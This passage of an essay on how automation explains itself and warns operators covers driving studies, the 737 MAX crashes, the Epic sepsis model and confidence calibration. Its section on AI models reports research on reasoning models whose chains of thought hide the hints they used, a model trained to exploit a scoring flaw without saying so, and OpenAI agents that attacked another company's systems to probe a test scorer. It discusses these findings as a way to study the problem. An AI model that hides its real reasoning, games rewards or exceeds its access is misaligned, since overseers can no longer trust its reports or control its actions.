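In Koo and colleagues' study, drivers who heard only the "how" message, "Car is braking", ran over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the "how" and "why" messages. Without the "how" message, adding the "why" message made no difference. The researchers suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave the situation to the car, even though they were still responsible for steering.

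The combined message was the safest, but drivers felt worst when they heard it and best with the "why" message alone. They also rated the car as more acceptable when it gave a reason. Koo and colleagues recommend the combined message for safety-critical situations and the "why" message for the rest. The dissertation *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* supports keeping messages short. In its four experiments, two in a simulator and two in a real car on public roads, advance alerts eased drivers' anxiety but too much information overwhelmed them.

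The driving result is weaker than the recommendation suggests. Koo and colleagues tested six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only on road-edge excursions. With the usual correction for testing six measures, that effect would narrowly miss significance. It is also odd that messages about braking would affect whether drivers run off the road.

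A second problem with applying these results to abnormal behaviour in general is that "Obstacle ahead" is a hazard warning as well as a reason, so drivers could have steered better simply because they knew there was something to avoid. The obstacle was also always real, so the experiment covers only a car responding correctly to something the driver may not have seen. A car that brakes because it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle could give the same message, and the driver might then accept the braking when it would be better to press the accelerator.

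### When a detailed explanation exposes mistakes

In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) studied explanations that contain mistakes. Their 39 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and took three rides, in varying order, of about four minutes each in a simulated self-driving car. The car announced what was around it and explained its actions.

On one ride the explanations were vague. The car called every moving vehicle a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign", which hid any errors in what it had recognised. On the other two rides the explanations were specific. One of these rides had a single error in 22 explanations, such as calling a car a van, and the other had 12 errors in 24, including a claim that a green traffic light was switched off. The car drove correctly throughout. Participants rated their feelings on seven-point scales.

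| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Frequent errors made passengers more anxious than they were on either of the other rides. Passengers also felt less safe on the ride with frequent errors than on the specific ride with one error. They wanted to take over significantly more than on the vague ride, but the difference in this wish between the two specific rides could have been chance. The abstract reports that vague explanations lowered felt safety, but the tests do not support that. Felt safety was almost the same on the vague ride as on the specific ride with one error, and the difference was not significant.

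Participants could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it 4.9 times on average during the ride with many errors and 1.6 times during the ride with one error. A button like this is an easy way to detect when a ride doesn't match passengers' expectations, and developers could use a log of the presses to decide which explanations to look at first.

Vague explanations calm passengers equally in safe and unsafe cars, so they do nothing for trust calibration. A manufacturer could still take these results as a reason to keep explanations vague, which has some merit when passengers cannot intervene and the car's errors are harmless. Omeiza and colleagues designed their study so that the errors were harmless. On a public road, passengers have good reason to be nervous in a car that misidentifies half of what it detects, and a remote operator would need to know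 about the errors to decide when to take over.

The researchers added the recognition errors while editing the explanations, so the errors did not affect how the car drove. When the car announced that it was stopping for a cyclist who was really a pedestrian, the false statement gave no information about the process that had stopped the car. Passengers had no way to know this, and they treated the explanation as evidence about the car's driving, as most people would.

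### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. They are the best-documented case of crews fighting automation whose actions they could not identify. In both, an automated system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail.

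MCAS took its data from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. All three causes of abnormal behaviour were present: the sensor gave false readings, the software responded to them as its designers had specified, and the pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

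The Lion Air crew saw many symptoms of the fault, but nothing in the cockpit identified its cause. The captain's control column vibrated to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. An alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors would have pointed towards the cause, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly. The captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times while the first officer looked for a checklist on unreliable airspeed. That checklist matched some of the symptoms but did not address the stabiliser.

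Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the flight in 2019. The report listed nine contributing factors, including the lack of any guidance on MCAS in the manuals and training, which made it harder for crews to respond properly. Another was incomplete record-keeping after the aircraft's previous flight, when the same problem had occurred. The crew of that flight, with an additional pilot in the cockpit, used two switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser and landed safely in Jakarta. Their log entry did not mention the continuous stall warning or using the switches, so the mechanics and the next crew did not learn of either.

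The earlier crew did not know about MCAS either, but they found the right action from the symptom alone. If there is time to deliver only one message, "cut power to the stabiliser" is more useful than an explanation of why it is moving. Boeing had relied on pilots reaching that action unaided. In safety recommendations published in September 2019, the NTSB criticised how Boeing had tested this assumption. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots never faced the other alerts at the same time. The NTSB recommended design standards for diagnostic tools that would make failure indications clearer and put them in order of priority.

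After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines a description of the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back with the manual wheel. Electrical power to the stabiliser later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. In their 2022 final report, Ethiopia's investigators attributed the accident to the repeated MCAS commands. The NTSB agreed that these were part of the cause, but wanted the report to acknowledge that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. Even if the NTSB is right, pilots needed to get the instruction early enough for the remedy to work, and in a form they could distinguish from the other alarms.

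### Explanations from AI models

Boeing's engineers could have written an accurate message for MCAS, because they had specified when it would act. Developers of large language models cannot do the same, because a model's behaviour is shaped by training and no one writes out the conditions for each response. A model asked why it gave an answer generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation is not guaranteed to match what happened inside the model. An unfaithful explanation, which does not name the real cause of the behaviour, can be as fluent as a faithful one, and more convincing if the real cause was embarrassing.

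Reasoning models seem to offer a way round this, because they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether those steps reveal what influenced the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, while others were more suspicious, such as an answer apparently obtained through unauthorised access.

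When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers inferred that it had used the hint, after allowing for chance switches. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

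The team also trained a model in artificial settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. A supervisor who read only the chain of thought would have seen a model working through the question and had no reason to suspect a problem with the scoring.

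Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages should not be applied to current models. The hints were also easy to use. A model can adopt a professor's suggestion without working anything out, so the suggestion need not appear in the chain of thought. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) makes this point. If a task is hard enough that the model has to reason in writing to complete it, the writing is much more likely to reveal what the model is doing. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about a complicated plan than about a simple bias, and the omission of a possible influence is weak evidence that the influence was absent.

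An operator can use the method of the hint experiment to test an AI model's explanation. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason. The operator can raise the income, leave everything else unchanged and run the application again, several times if the model's answers vary. If the model still rejects it, low income was not the deciding factor. The test also makes the contrast explicit by checking what would have had to be different for the model to approve the loan. It is less informative when several factors would each have been enough for a rejection, and it cannot be used for an action that nobody can safely repeat.

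Investigators sometimes have to explain abnormal behaviour from records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in August 2026 after agents run by OpenAI attacked another company's systems during a test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. This affects the remedy, because securing the answers would not remove an incentive to probe the scorer.

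Motives reconstructed in this way remain inferences. An agent's written reasoning can fail to reflect why it acted, in a log just as on a screen, so an investigator should compare it with the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the messages it sent. This is possible only if the system recorded those actions separately from the agent's own account.

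## Telling operators why the automation might err

METR could explain what OpenAI's agents had done only after the attack was over, but a warning about likely errors is useful only if operators get it beforehand. Such a warning also applies to more than one event. A nurse who is told that the robot cannot detect glass doors can predict collisions, whereas "the robot stopped because of the trolley" explains only one stop.

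*A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), describes the December 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 that was descending through a valley towards Cali, Colombia. The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon near Cali into the flight computer. The computer listed a Bogotá beacon with a similar code first, and the crew selected it from habit. The aircraft turned towards Bogotá and hit a mountain. An explanation of the turn would have reached the crew only after the aircraft was off course. They needed to know in advance that the first beacon listed may be the wrong one when several match, so that they would check its position before selecting it.

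The computer was working as its designers intended. In a warning, then, an error is any output that is wrong for the operator's task.

### The camouflaged soldier experiments

The best-known evidence on warnings of this kind comes from *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, and said whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer.

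The Army report describes the group's earlier experiments with the same task. Students saw about 200 slides for roughly three-quarters of a second each, and about half the slides showed a soldier. The researchers called the aid a "contrast detector" and told students that it scanned each picture for contrasts suggesting a human being.

Students began with high expectations. In one earlier experiment, students predicted that the aid would make an average of only 14 errors in 200 slides, even though the researchers had told them it was not perfect. Students who expected help from another person predicted that the person would make 46.

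Many students nevertheless rejected the aid after working alongside it. In some of the earlier experiments, students answered first and then saw the aid's answer. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own correct answers or the aid's on ten random slides. Among students who had learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81% still chose their own answers.

The 2003 studies also found that students who had seen the aid make errors distrusted even reliable aids. As a remedy, the researchers tried telling some students why the aid might err. They explained roughly that the detector searched for shapes people often take, and that other things, such as the shading from a tree, sometimes take similar shapes. Students who knew this trusted and relied on the aid more.

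Unfortunately, they did so even when the aid did not warrant it. Suppose a student would make 40 errors in 200 slides, one aid would make 20, and another would make 80. If the explanation persuades the student to hand the task to whichever aid is available, it prevents 20 errors with the first aid and adds 40 with the second.

The explanation said why the aid might err but not how often, so it may have made the errors look like excusable exceptions. It was also hard to apply to a particular slide, because any wooded scene has shadows and three-quarters of a second is not long enough to examine them. The result looks like a change in response bias. The earlier experiments could not reveal better sensitivity, because students chose once for ten slides and had to accept all of the aid's answers or none.

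Other descriptions of an aid can have a similar effect. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students searched simulated radar images for enemy targets. Spain and Bliss described the aid to some students as highly advanced and to others as obsolete, without saying when it would fail. When the images were poor and the aid's confidence was 50%, students with the "advanced" aid reported a target on 15.7 of 24 trials, compared with 12.8 for the others. They also raised more false alarms, although both groups had a target in half of these trials.

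*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found that telling people how often a target recognition system raised false alarms increased their trust in it, but by no more when the rate was low than when it was high. The system's overall reliability was the same at both rates, so equal trust was reasonable. Still, the finding fits the suspicion that people sometimes trust a system more simply because someone has told them about it.

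Errors do not always discourage people from using automation. In an experiment described in the Army report, students saw the aid's answer before giving their own, and misuse became the bigger problem. They had an estimated 27% chance of error when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right, and this pattern held whether the aid was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. In an experiment by Lee and Moray, people running a simulated orange juice plant rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after a failure.

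A designer should therefore find out whether operators already trust the automation too little or too much. Explaining its errors may help if operators reject a good system after a few mistakes. If they already accept nearly everything it does, the same explanation could make them over-rely on it even more, unless it also helps them spot when the automation is wrong.

### From a pile of errors to a usable warning

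*Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) defines error management as detecting, understanding and correcting errors. It reviews research on the factors that affect error management, including features of the automation, the person and the task, and identifies those that design and training could improve. A warning can help operators detect, understand and correct errors if it tells them what sign to look for, the reason behind it and what to do. The explanation in the soldier experiments gave only the reason.

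The following procedure produces warnings with all three.

1. **Collect errors.** Include the cases in which the automation stayed silent when it should have acted, since operators rarely report these. Keep a sample of correct outputs as well. If half of a sepsis alarm's false alarms concern patients over 80, that may look like a cause, but it means nothing if half of the correct alarms do too.
2. **Group them by cause.** A wrong heart rate can come from a typing slip or a loose sensor, and the two call for different checks. If two people sort the same errors separately and produce very different groups, the causes need more investigation.
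3. **Keep the causes an operator can recognise in the moment.** The sign must be visible before the decision, without tests or data that arrive later. The other causes should go to the developers, who may be able to remove them.
4. **State each cause as a condition, an error and an action.** For the soldier task: "Where a tree casts a shadow the size of a person, the detector may report a soldier who isn't there, so look for a second sign, such as equipment."
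5. **Check that people can predict new errors.** Give them cases that played no part in writing the warning and ask whether the automation will be right. Compare their answers with those of people who did not get the warning, and count the correct outputs they wrongly suspect as well as the errors they foresee.

The operator also has to be able to take the action in step 4 when it is needed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew no longer could by the time they used the cutout switches.

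### When the biggest cause is the hardest to see

Warning operators about the most common cause of error can be a mistake, though designers will naturally want to do it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the sepsis alarm sounds 1,000 times in a year and 200 of those alarms are false. The hospital traces 120 of the false alarms to undiagnosed chronic inflammation and 50 to loose sensors, while the other 30 remain unexplained.

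Nurses can see a loose sensor but not undiagnosed inflammation. If the hospital warns them about inflammation, they can only guess whether it is present, and they suspect it in one in five false alarms and one in five genuine ones.

| | Undiagnosed inflammation | Loose sensor |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms with this cause | 120 | 50 |
| Alarms in which nurses suspect it | 200 | 55 |
| False alarms among those | 40 | 47 |
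| Genuine alarms among those | 160 | 8 |
| Share that are false | 20% | 85% |

A fifth of all alarms are false, and so are a fifth of the alarms in which nurses suspect inflammation, so the warning about inflammation doesn't help them pick out false alarms. If they dismissed every alarm they suspected, they would avoid 40 unnecessary calls to a doctor but ignore 160 patients who needed one. The warning about loose sensors covers fewer than half as many errors, but nurses who suspect a loose sensor are usually right.

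Even so, nurses should not dismiss the 55 alarms in which they suspect a loose sensor, because eight of them are genuine. They could reattach the sensor and take another reading, which would delay treatment for those eight patients by a minute or so. The hospital should report the inflammation problem to the company that makes the alarm. The overall reliability figure should also include the false alarms this problem causes, because nurses will keep getting them without being able to identify them.

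### Error boundaries

Some systems are much easier to write warnings for than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases an AI system gets right and those it gets wrong. A boundary is parsimonious if it can be described briefly. "Wrong on blue squares" is more parsimonious than "wrong on small blue squares and large red circles". A boundary is stochastic if the errors are inconsistent, for example if the system fails on 70% of blue squares.

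They tested both properties with crowd workers on a simulated assembly line. An AI system recommended whether to treat each object as defective. Workers could accept the recommendation or work out the answer themselves, which was safe but earned less. The objects differed in simple features such as colour and shape. Nobody told the workers in which cases the system failed, so they had to learn this from feedback. The researchers varied the error boundary and measured how well the workers did.

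Workers generally did better when the boundary was simple and consistent, and when objects had fewer features. Accepting a wrong recommendation cost several times as much as accepting a right one earned, so accuracy alone was not worth much to them. For example, if a right acceptance earns 4 cents and a wrong one costs 16, a worker who always accepts the recommendations of a system that is right 80% of the time earns nothing on average, and has to learn when to refuse them to make money.

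A less accurate system can therefore give better results when paired with an operator. Suppose one system is right in 90 of 100 cases and its errors follow no pattern, so the operator accepts every output, for a total of 90. A second system is right in 85 cases, and all 15 errors share an obvious sign. If the operator takes over those 15 cases and gets 12 right, the total is 97. This advantage depends on the operator noticing the sign. If the operator notices it in only five of the 15 cases and gets four of those right, the total is 89, one fewer than with the first system.

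*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, a 2021 paper on research in the US military's explainable AI programme, draws a similar conclusion from a combat game. The researchers had built failures into the AI players. One AI stopped attacking and moved towards the enemy whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants with a better understanding of the AI chose better moments to switch it on. Those who understood its failure condition could also keep the AI working by positioning their own units to draw enemies out of that quadrant.

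In both experiments the researchers designed the errors, so there was a rule that described them. A trained model's errors may have no short description. *Brittle AI* suggests taking this into account when building the system, and choosing a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI if it makes a better teammate. That choice could be hard to defend to a customer who compares products on accuracy.

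Even a good rule for when to trust the automation can go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter paper by Bansal's team, describes a user's mental model as a function that assigns each input either "trust" or "don't trust". Users build this function over many interactions, and a software update can suddenly make it wrong. Suppose an update corrects 30 errors and introduces 10 new ones. The system is more accurate, but the 10 new errors occur in cases where users have learned to accept its output without checking. The team wants updates to stay compatible with users' expectations. Where that isn't possible, the supplier should rewrite the warnings with each release and tell users what has changed.

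### Teaching people when an AI fails

Learning a system's failures by trial and error is slow, and in a hospital the errors can harm people. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) instead gave people behaviour descriptions, which are short statements of how an AI system performs on particular groups of cases. An example for a bird classifier might be that it often confuses two similar species.

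A study with 225 participants tested the idea on three tasks: detecting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and classifying birds. The descriptions could make people and AI more accurate together by helping people notice the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were. This is a better outcome than in the soldier experiments, probably because a description tied to a recognisable group of cases shows people when to accept the system's answers as well as when to doubt them.

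The researchers had to know which groups of cases to describe. Mozannar and colleagues automated this step in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their method searches for groups of cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and uses a language model to describe each group. People then practise on examples with feedback. This training improved accuracy by about 5% when people looked for traffic lights in poor images, but it did not produce the same benefit when they answered questions with help from a chatbot. Showing people advice on when to rely on the AI, without training them first, did not work as well as the training.

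A simpler approach is to tell people what information the system uses. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested this in a simplified ship collision-avoidance task with an imperfect aid. In the first experiment, some participants were told before the task which attributes of the situation the aid used. Those participants followed its recommendations more often and performed better.

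Instructions like these can also help people predict errors, because the aid does not use any information missing from the list. A navigator who knows that an aid uses only distance and speed can expect errors when another ship turns. But greater compliance would have improved performance even if participants had not learned to predict errors, provided the aid was usually better than they were. As with the soldier experiments, a rise in compliance does not show how the correct rejection rate changed.

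Training people to use a system does not necessarily teach them when it fails. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave business consultants a task chosen so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the correct answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those who also received an overview of how to use it effectively. The overview may have made consultants more confident in the model without helping them see that it was unsuitable for this task.

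The term "jagged frontier" describes how a language model can succeed at a task that people find hard and fail at one that looks easier. Operators therefore cannot use their own sense of difficulty as a warning sign. Researchers are still studying how errors, difficulty and reliance are related, for instance in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). Training should include some easy-looking cases that the model gets wrong, because operators are unlikely to suspect those on their own.

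### Model cards, system cards and unknown failings

Developers already publish lists of known failings. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, evaluation data, performance for different groups and conditions, and caveats. One of their example cards, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, shows that the model's "smiling" labels are wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

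That finding nearly meets the requirements for a warning, since anyone looking at the photograph can usually recognise the condition, but it lacks an action, such as having a person check the label. Many entries on model cards are harder to turn into warnings. A statement that performance may decline on data unlike the training data is true of almost any model, and a user who has never seen the training data cannot tell when new data differs from it.

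AI companies publish long documents, called system cards, for large models and the products built on them. These describe the tests the company ran, the failings it found and the safeguards it added. They are mostly useful to researchers, regulators and customers deciding whether to adopt a model. Someone using the model to draft a contract is unlikely to find the relevant paragraph in time, so the organisation that deploys the model has to pick out the few failings that matter for that work and put them where the person will see them.

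The GPT-4 system card, published in 2023, reports that the model could produce convincing false statements. OpenAI observed that this could become more dangerous as models became more truthful, because users who find a model right on familiar subjects come to trust it on unfamiliar ones. Such errors are particularly hard to warn users about. The warning "It sometimes invents facts" gives no indication of when this is likely, so it suggests checking either everything or nothing. A lawyer can act on a much narrower warning, such as "It may invent case citations, so look each one up before you file."

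Fallon and Blaha (2018), in *Improving Automation Transparency*, suggest that existing transparency frameworks may not fully account for the difficulties of machine learning. One such difficulty is knowing what to warn operators about. Developers mostly discover a trained model's failings through testing or from users, so they can warn only about failings that someone has already found.

Testing easily misses rare failures. Suppose a model fails under a condition that occurs in one case out of 10,000. A random test of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of including no such case, so the model will probably pass. A hospital group that uses it on 10,000 patients a month will then see the failure about once a month.

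Deliberately searching for a system's errors improves the odds of finding them. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost invited people to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong, and paid them more for errors the classifier was confident about. People are good at thinking of strange cases that random sampling rarely finds. Such a search adds to the list of known errors, but nobody can be sure that the list is complete.

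A list of failings may also lead operators to relax when none of the listed conditions is present. Suppliers can counter this by reporting how many of the collected errors the list explains, and by making it easy for operators to report errors that don't fit it. In the sepsis example, nurses should know that 30 of the year's 200 false alarms had no known cause, and that many more had a cause they could not have seen from the bedside.

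## Showing how reliable the automation is

Operators can use an error rate even when nobody knows what causes the errors. The invented sepsis alarm sounded 1,000 times in a year and was wrong 200 times, so a nurse who hears it can expect about four alarms in five to be genuine. But that figure leaves out the patients for whom the alarm didn't sound, and it may hide large differences between groups of patients. It also doesn't help the nurse tell whether a particular alarm is false.

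### Overall reliability, reliability by condition and confidence

A designer can show reliability as one overall figure or as separate figures for different circumstances, such as each ward or each kind of weather. The display can also show confidence information, which is the automation's estimate of its own reliability in the current case.

Suppose an aid that identifies ships is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 55% of the time in fog, and half the days are foggy. Its overall reliability is 75%. An operator who knows only that figure will trust the aid too little on clear days and too much on foggy ones. Giving separate figures for clear weather and fog solves this, because the operator can see which one applies. The aid might also display its confidence in each identification, such as 40% for a blurred image and 80% for a sharper one on the same foggy day.

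Overall reliability helps a manager decide whether to use the aid at all. Reliability by condition helps the operator decide when to use it, and confidence information helps the operator decide whether to trust a single output. Both reliability figures are based on counts of past cases, so they can go out of date. Confidence is an estimate, so the developer has to check it before anyone relies on it.

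Operators may not react when a display shows that the automation's reliability has changed. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants could either let a drone look for potholes or inspect the road themselves. They could see and hear when bad weather set in, and an indicator showed that the drone had become much less reliable. Participants who received no further prompt kept relying on it, although they would have done better inspecting the road themselves. Those who received a verbal cue to reconsider were significantly better at telling potholes from normal road, though overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

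### Why a "95% accurate" alarm can be wrong five times out of six

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport officer whose scanner catches 95% of threats and sounds falsely for 5% of harmless bags. One bag in 100 contains a threat. The chance that an alarm is genuine follows from Bayes' rule:

P(threat | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

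It is easier to see why with 10,000 bags.

| | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Silence | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are genuine. The scanner flags only a small share of harmless bags, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber real ones. The base rate is the share of cases that are events, here 1%. If 30% of bags contained threats, 89% of the same scanner's alarms would be genuine.

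Overall reliability is a poor guide when events are rare. The scanner is correct for 9,500 of the 10,000 bags (95%), but a broken scanner that never sounded an alarm would be correct for 99%.

When the scanner sounds an alarm, the officer needs to know how often alarms are right, and when it stays silent, how often silence is right. These figures, called predictive values, are 16% and 99.95% in the example. Suppliers more often publish the share of events a product catches and the share of non-events it passes, because they can measure these without knowing the customer's base rate. To get the predictive values, the officer would have to combine those shares with the base rate, a calculation people find hard even when they know the base rate.

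Du and colleagues tested whether it matters which reliability figures people are given. Their 60 participants kept a simulated swarm of drones level while searching the drones' photographs for people, and could see only one task at a time. An automated detector sounded an alert when it found a person, and participants could accept its result or switch screens to check. Each participant learned the detector's overall reliability, its predictive values, or its rates of catching threats and passing safe scenes. These figures differed even for the same detector. The less reliable version was right 74% of the time overall, 54% of the time when it sounded an alert, and 92% of the time when it stayed silent. It caught 87% of threats and passed 69% of safe scenes.

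With this version, participants who knew the predictive values left a silent detector unchecked 84% of the time, compared with 47% for those who knew its overall reliability and 38% for those who knew the catch and pass rates. Checking more often did not make participants significantly better at finding people, but it left less time for the drones. Participants who knew the catch and pass rates had the lowest combined scores on the two tasks. The other two groups did not differ significantly.

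Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of figure, so a designer who measured only trust would have missed the effect. The researchers did not tell participants the base rate, which may have made the catch and pass rates look less useful than they can be. Du and colleagues also cite evidence that people reason more accurately with counts than with percentages, so "Of the last 100 alarms, 16 were real" is probably a better message for the airport officer than any of the percentages.

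### The Epic sepsis model

A reliability figure can also be wrong for one site because it was measured at others. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, included a sepsis prediction model in its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

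In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Among the patients it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, so the alert could have added little for most of the others.

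One reason for the gap was that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Another was that the model used doctors' orders as inputs, including orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by flagging cases doctors already suspected. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The objection is fair for the threshold, but changing the threshold does not change the AUC.

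In 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. A 2024 study in *NEJM AI* by Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured the earlier model's accuracy at different points in a patient's stay. Using predictions from the whole stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above other patients 87% of the time. Using only predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, it did so 53% of the time. An early warning system's accuracy matters most before doctors suspect anything, and an average over the whole stay conceals how accurate it is then.

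The share of a model's sepsis alerts that are correct depends on how common sepsis is, even if the model works equally well everywhere. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and gives false alerts for 10% of other patients. On a ward where 15% of patients develop sepsis, 59% of its alerts are correct, but on a ward where 3% of patients do, only 20% are. A hospital can measure its own figure by running the model for a few months without showing staff the alerts, then comparing them with what happened to the patients. It has to repeat the measurement when circumstances change. The Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after Covid-19 changed its mix of patients and caused false alerts.

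### Checking whether confidence is calibrated

An aid's confidence is calibrated if the aid is right in 70% of the cases where it displays 70% confidence, and likewise for every other value. This is different from trust calibration, which concerns how far an operator trusts the aid.

To check the displayed confidence, a developer collects cases with known answers, groups the aid's outputs by confidence and counts the correct ones in each group. The cases should come from the place where operators will use the aid. Here is an invented result for 1,000 cases.

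| Displayed confidence | Cases | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% | 1 point |
| 75% | 300 | 201 | 67% | 8 points |
| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of cases, is 7.6 points. The worst problem is that the aid is most overconfident when it displays 90%, when operators are least likely to check, and the average doesn't show this. Results from small groups can also be misleading. Even if an aid is right 90% of the time, a group of 20 cases will contain four or more errors about 13% of the time.

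To be useful, displayed confidence values have to be well calibrated and also separate likely successes from likely failures. An aid that is right in 75% of cases and displays "75%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't tell which outputs to doubt. The Brier score measures both properties together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), so lower is better.

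Operators can also be less well calibrated than the tool they use. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* tested a tool that gave the probability of hazardous weather along a flight path. It rated people's own judgements with a Brier skill score, where 0 means no improvement over having no support and 1 means perfect forecasts. People with the most accurate version scored 0.41, while those with a version close to current forecasts scored only 0.07. More accurate probabilities improved people's judgements, but people did not simply adopt them, and their calibration stayed well below the tool's in every case.

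### Telling pilots how confident the aid is

The best-known experiment in favour of showing confidence information is McGuirl and Sarter's (2006), reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. They gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling icing on aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence.

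The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. McGuirl and Sarter argue that an operator who knows only an aid's overall reliability cannot decide case by case whether to follow its advice. Stalls are a much more convincing measure than trust ratings, and the pilots were experienced.

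The details make the result less general. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, report that the pilots' aid was right in 89% of cases when its confidence was high and in 25% when it was low. Some pilots always disagreed with low-confidence advice. With only two options, that strategy succeeds 75% of the time and rejects correct advice the other 25%. Low confidence therefore usually meant that the other option was right.

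### Graded alarms

An alarm's colour or wording can show how likely an event is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed such "likelihood alarms" in 1988. An ordinary alarm has one threshold, which designers usually set low to avoid missing events, so it gives many false alarms and operators start to ignore it. A likelihood alarm adds a second threshold, so it gives a full alarm when an event is likely and a milder warning when one is only possible. Sorkin's team tested the idea on only four people.

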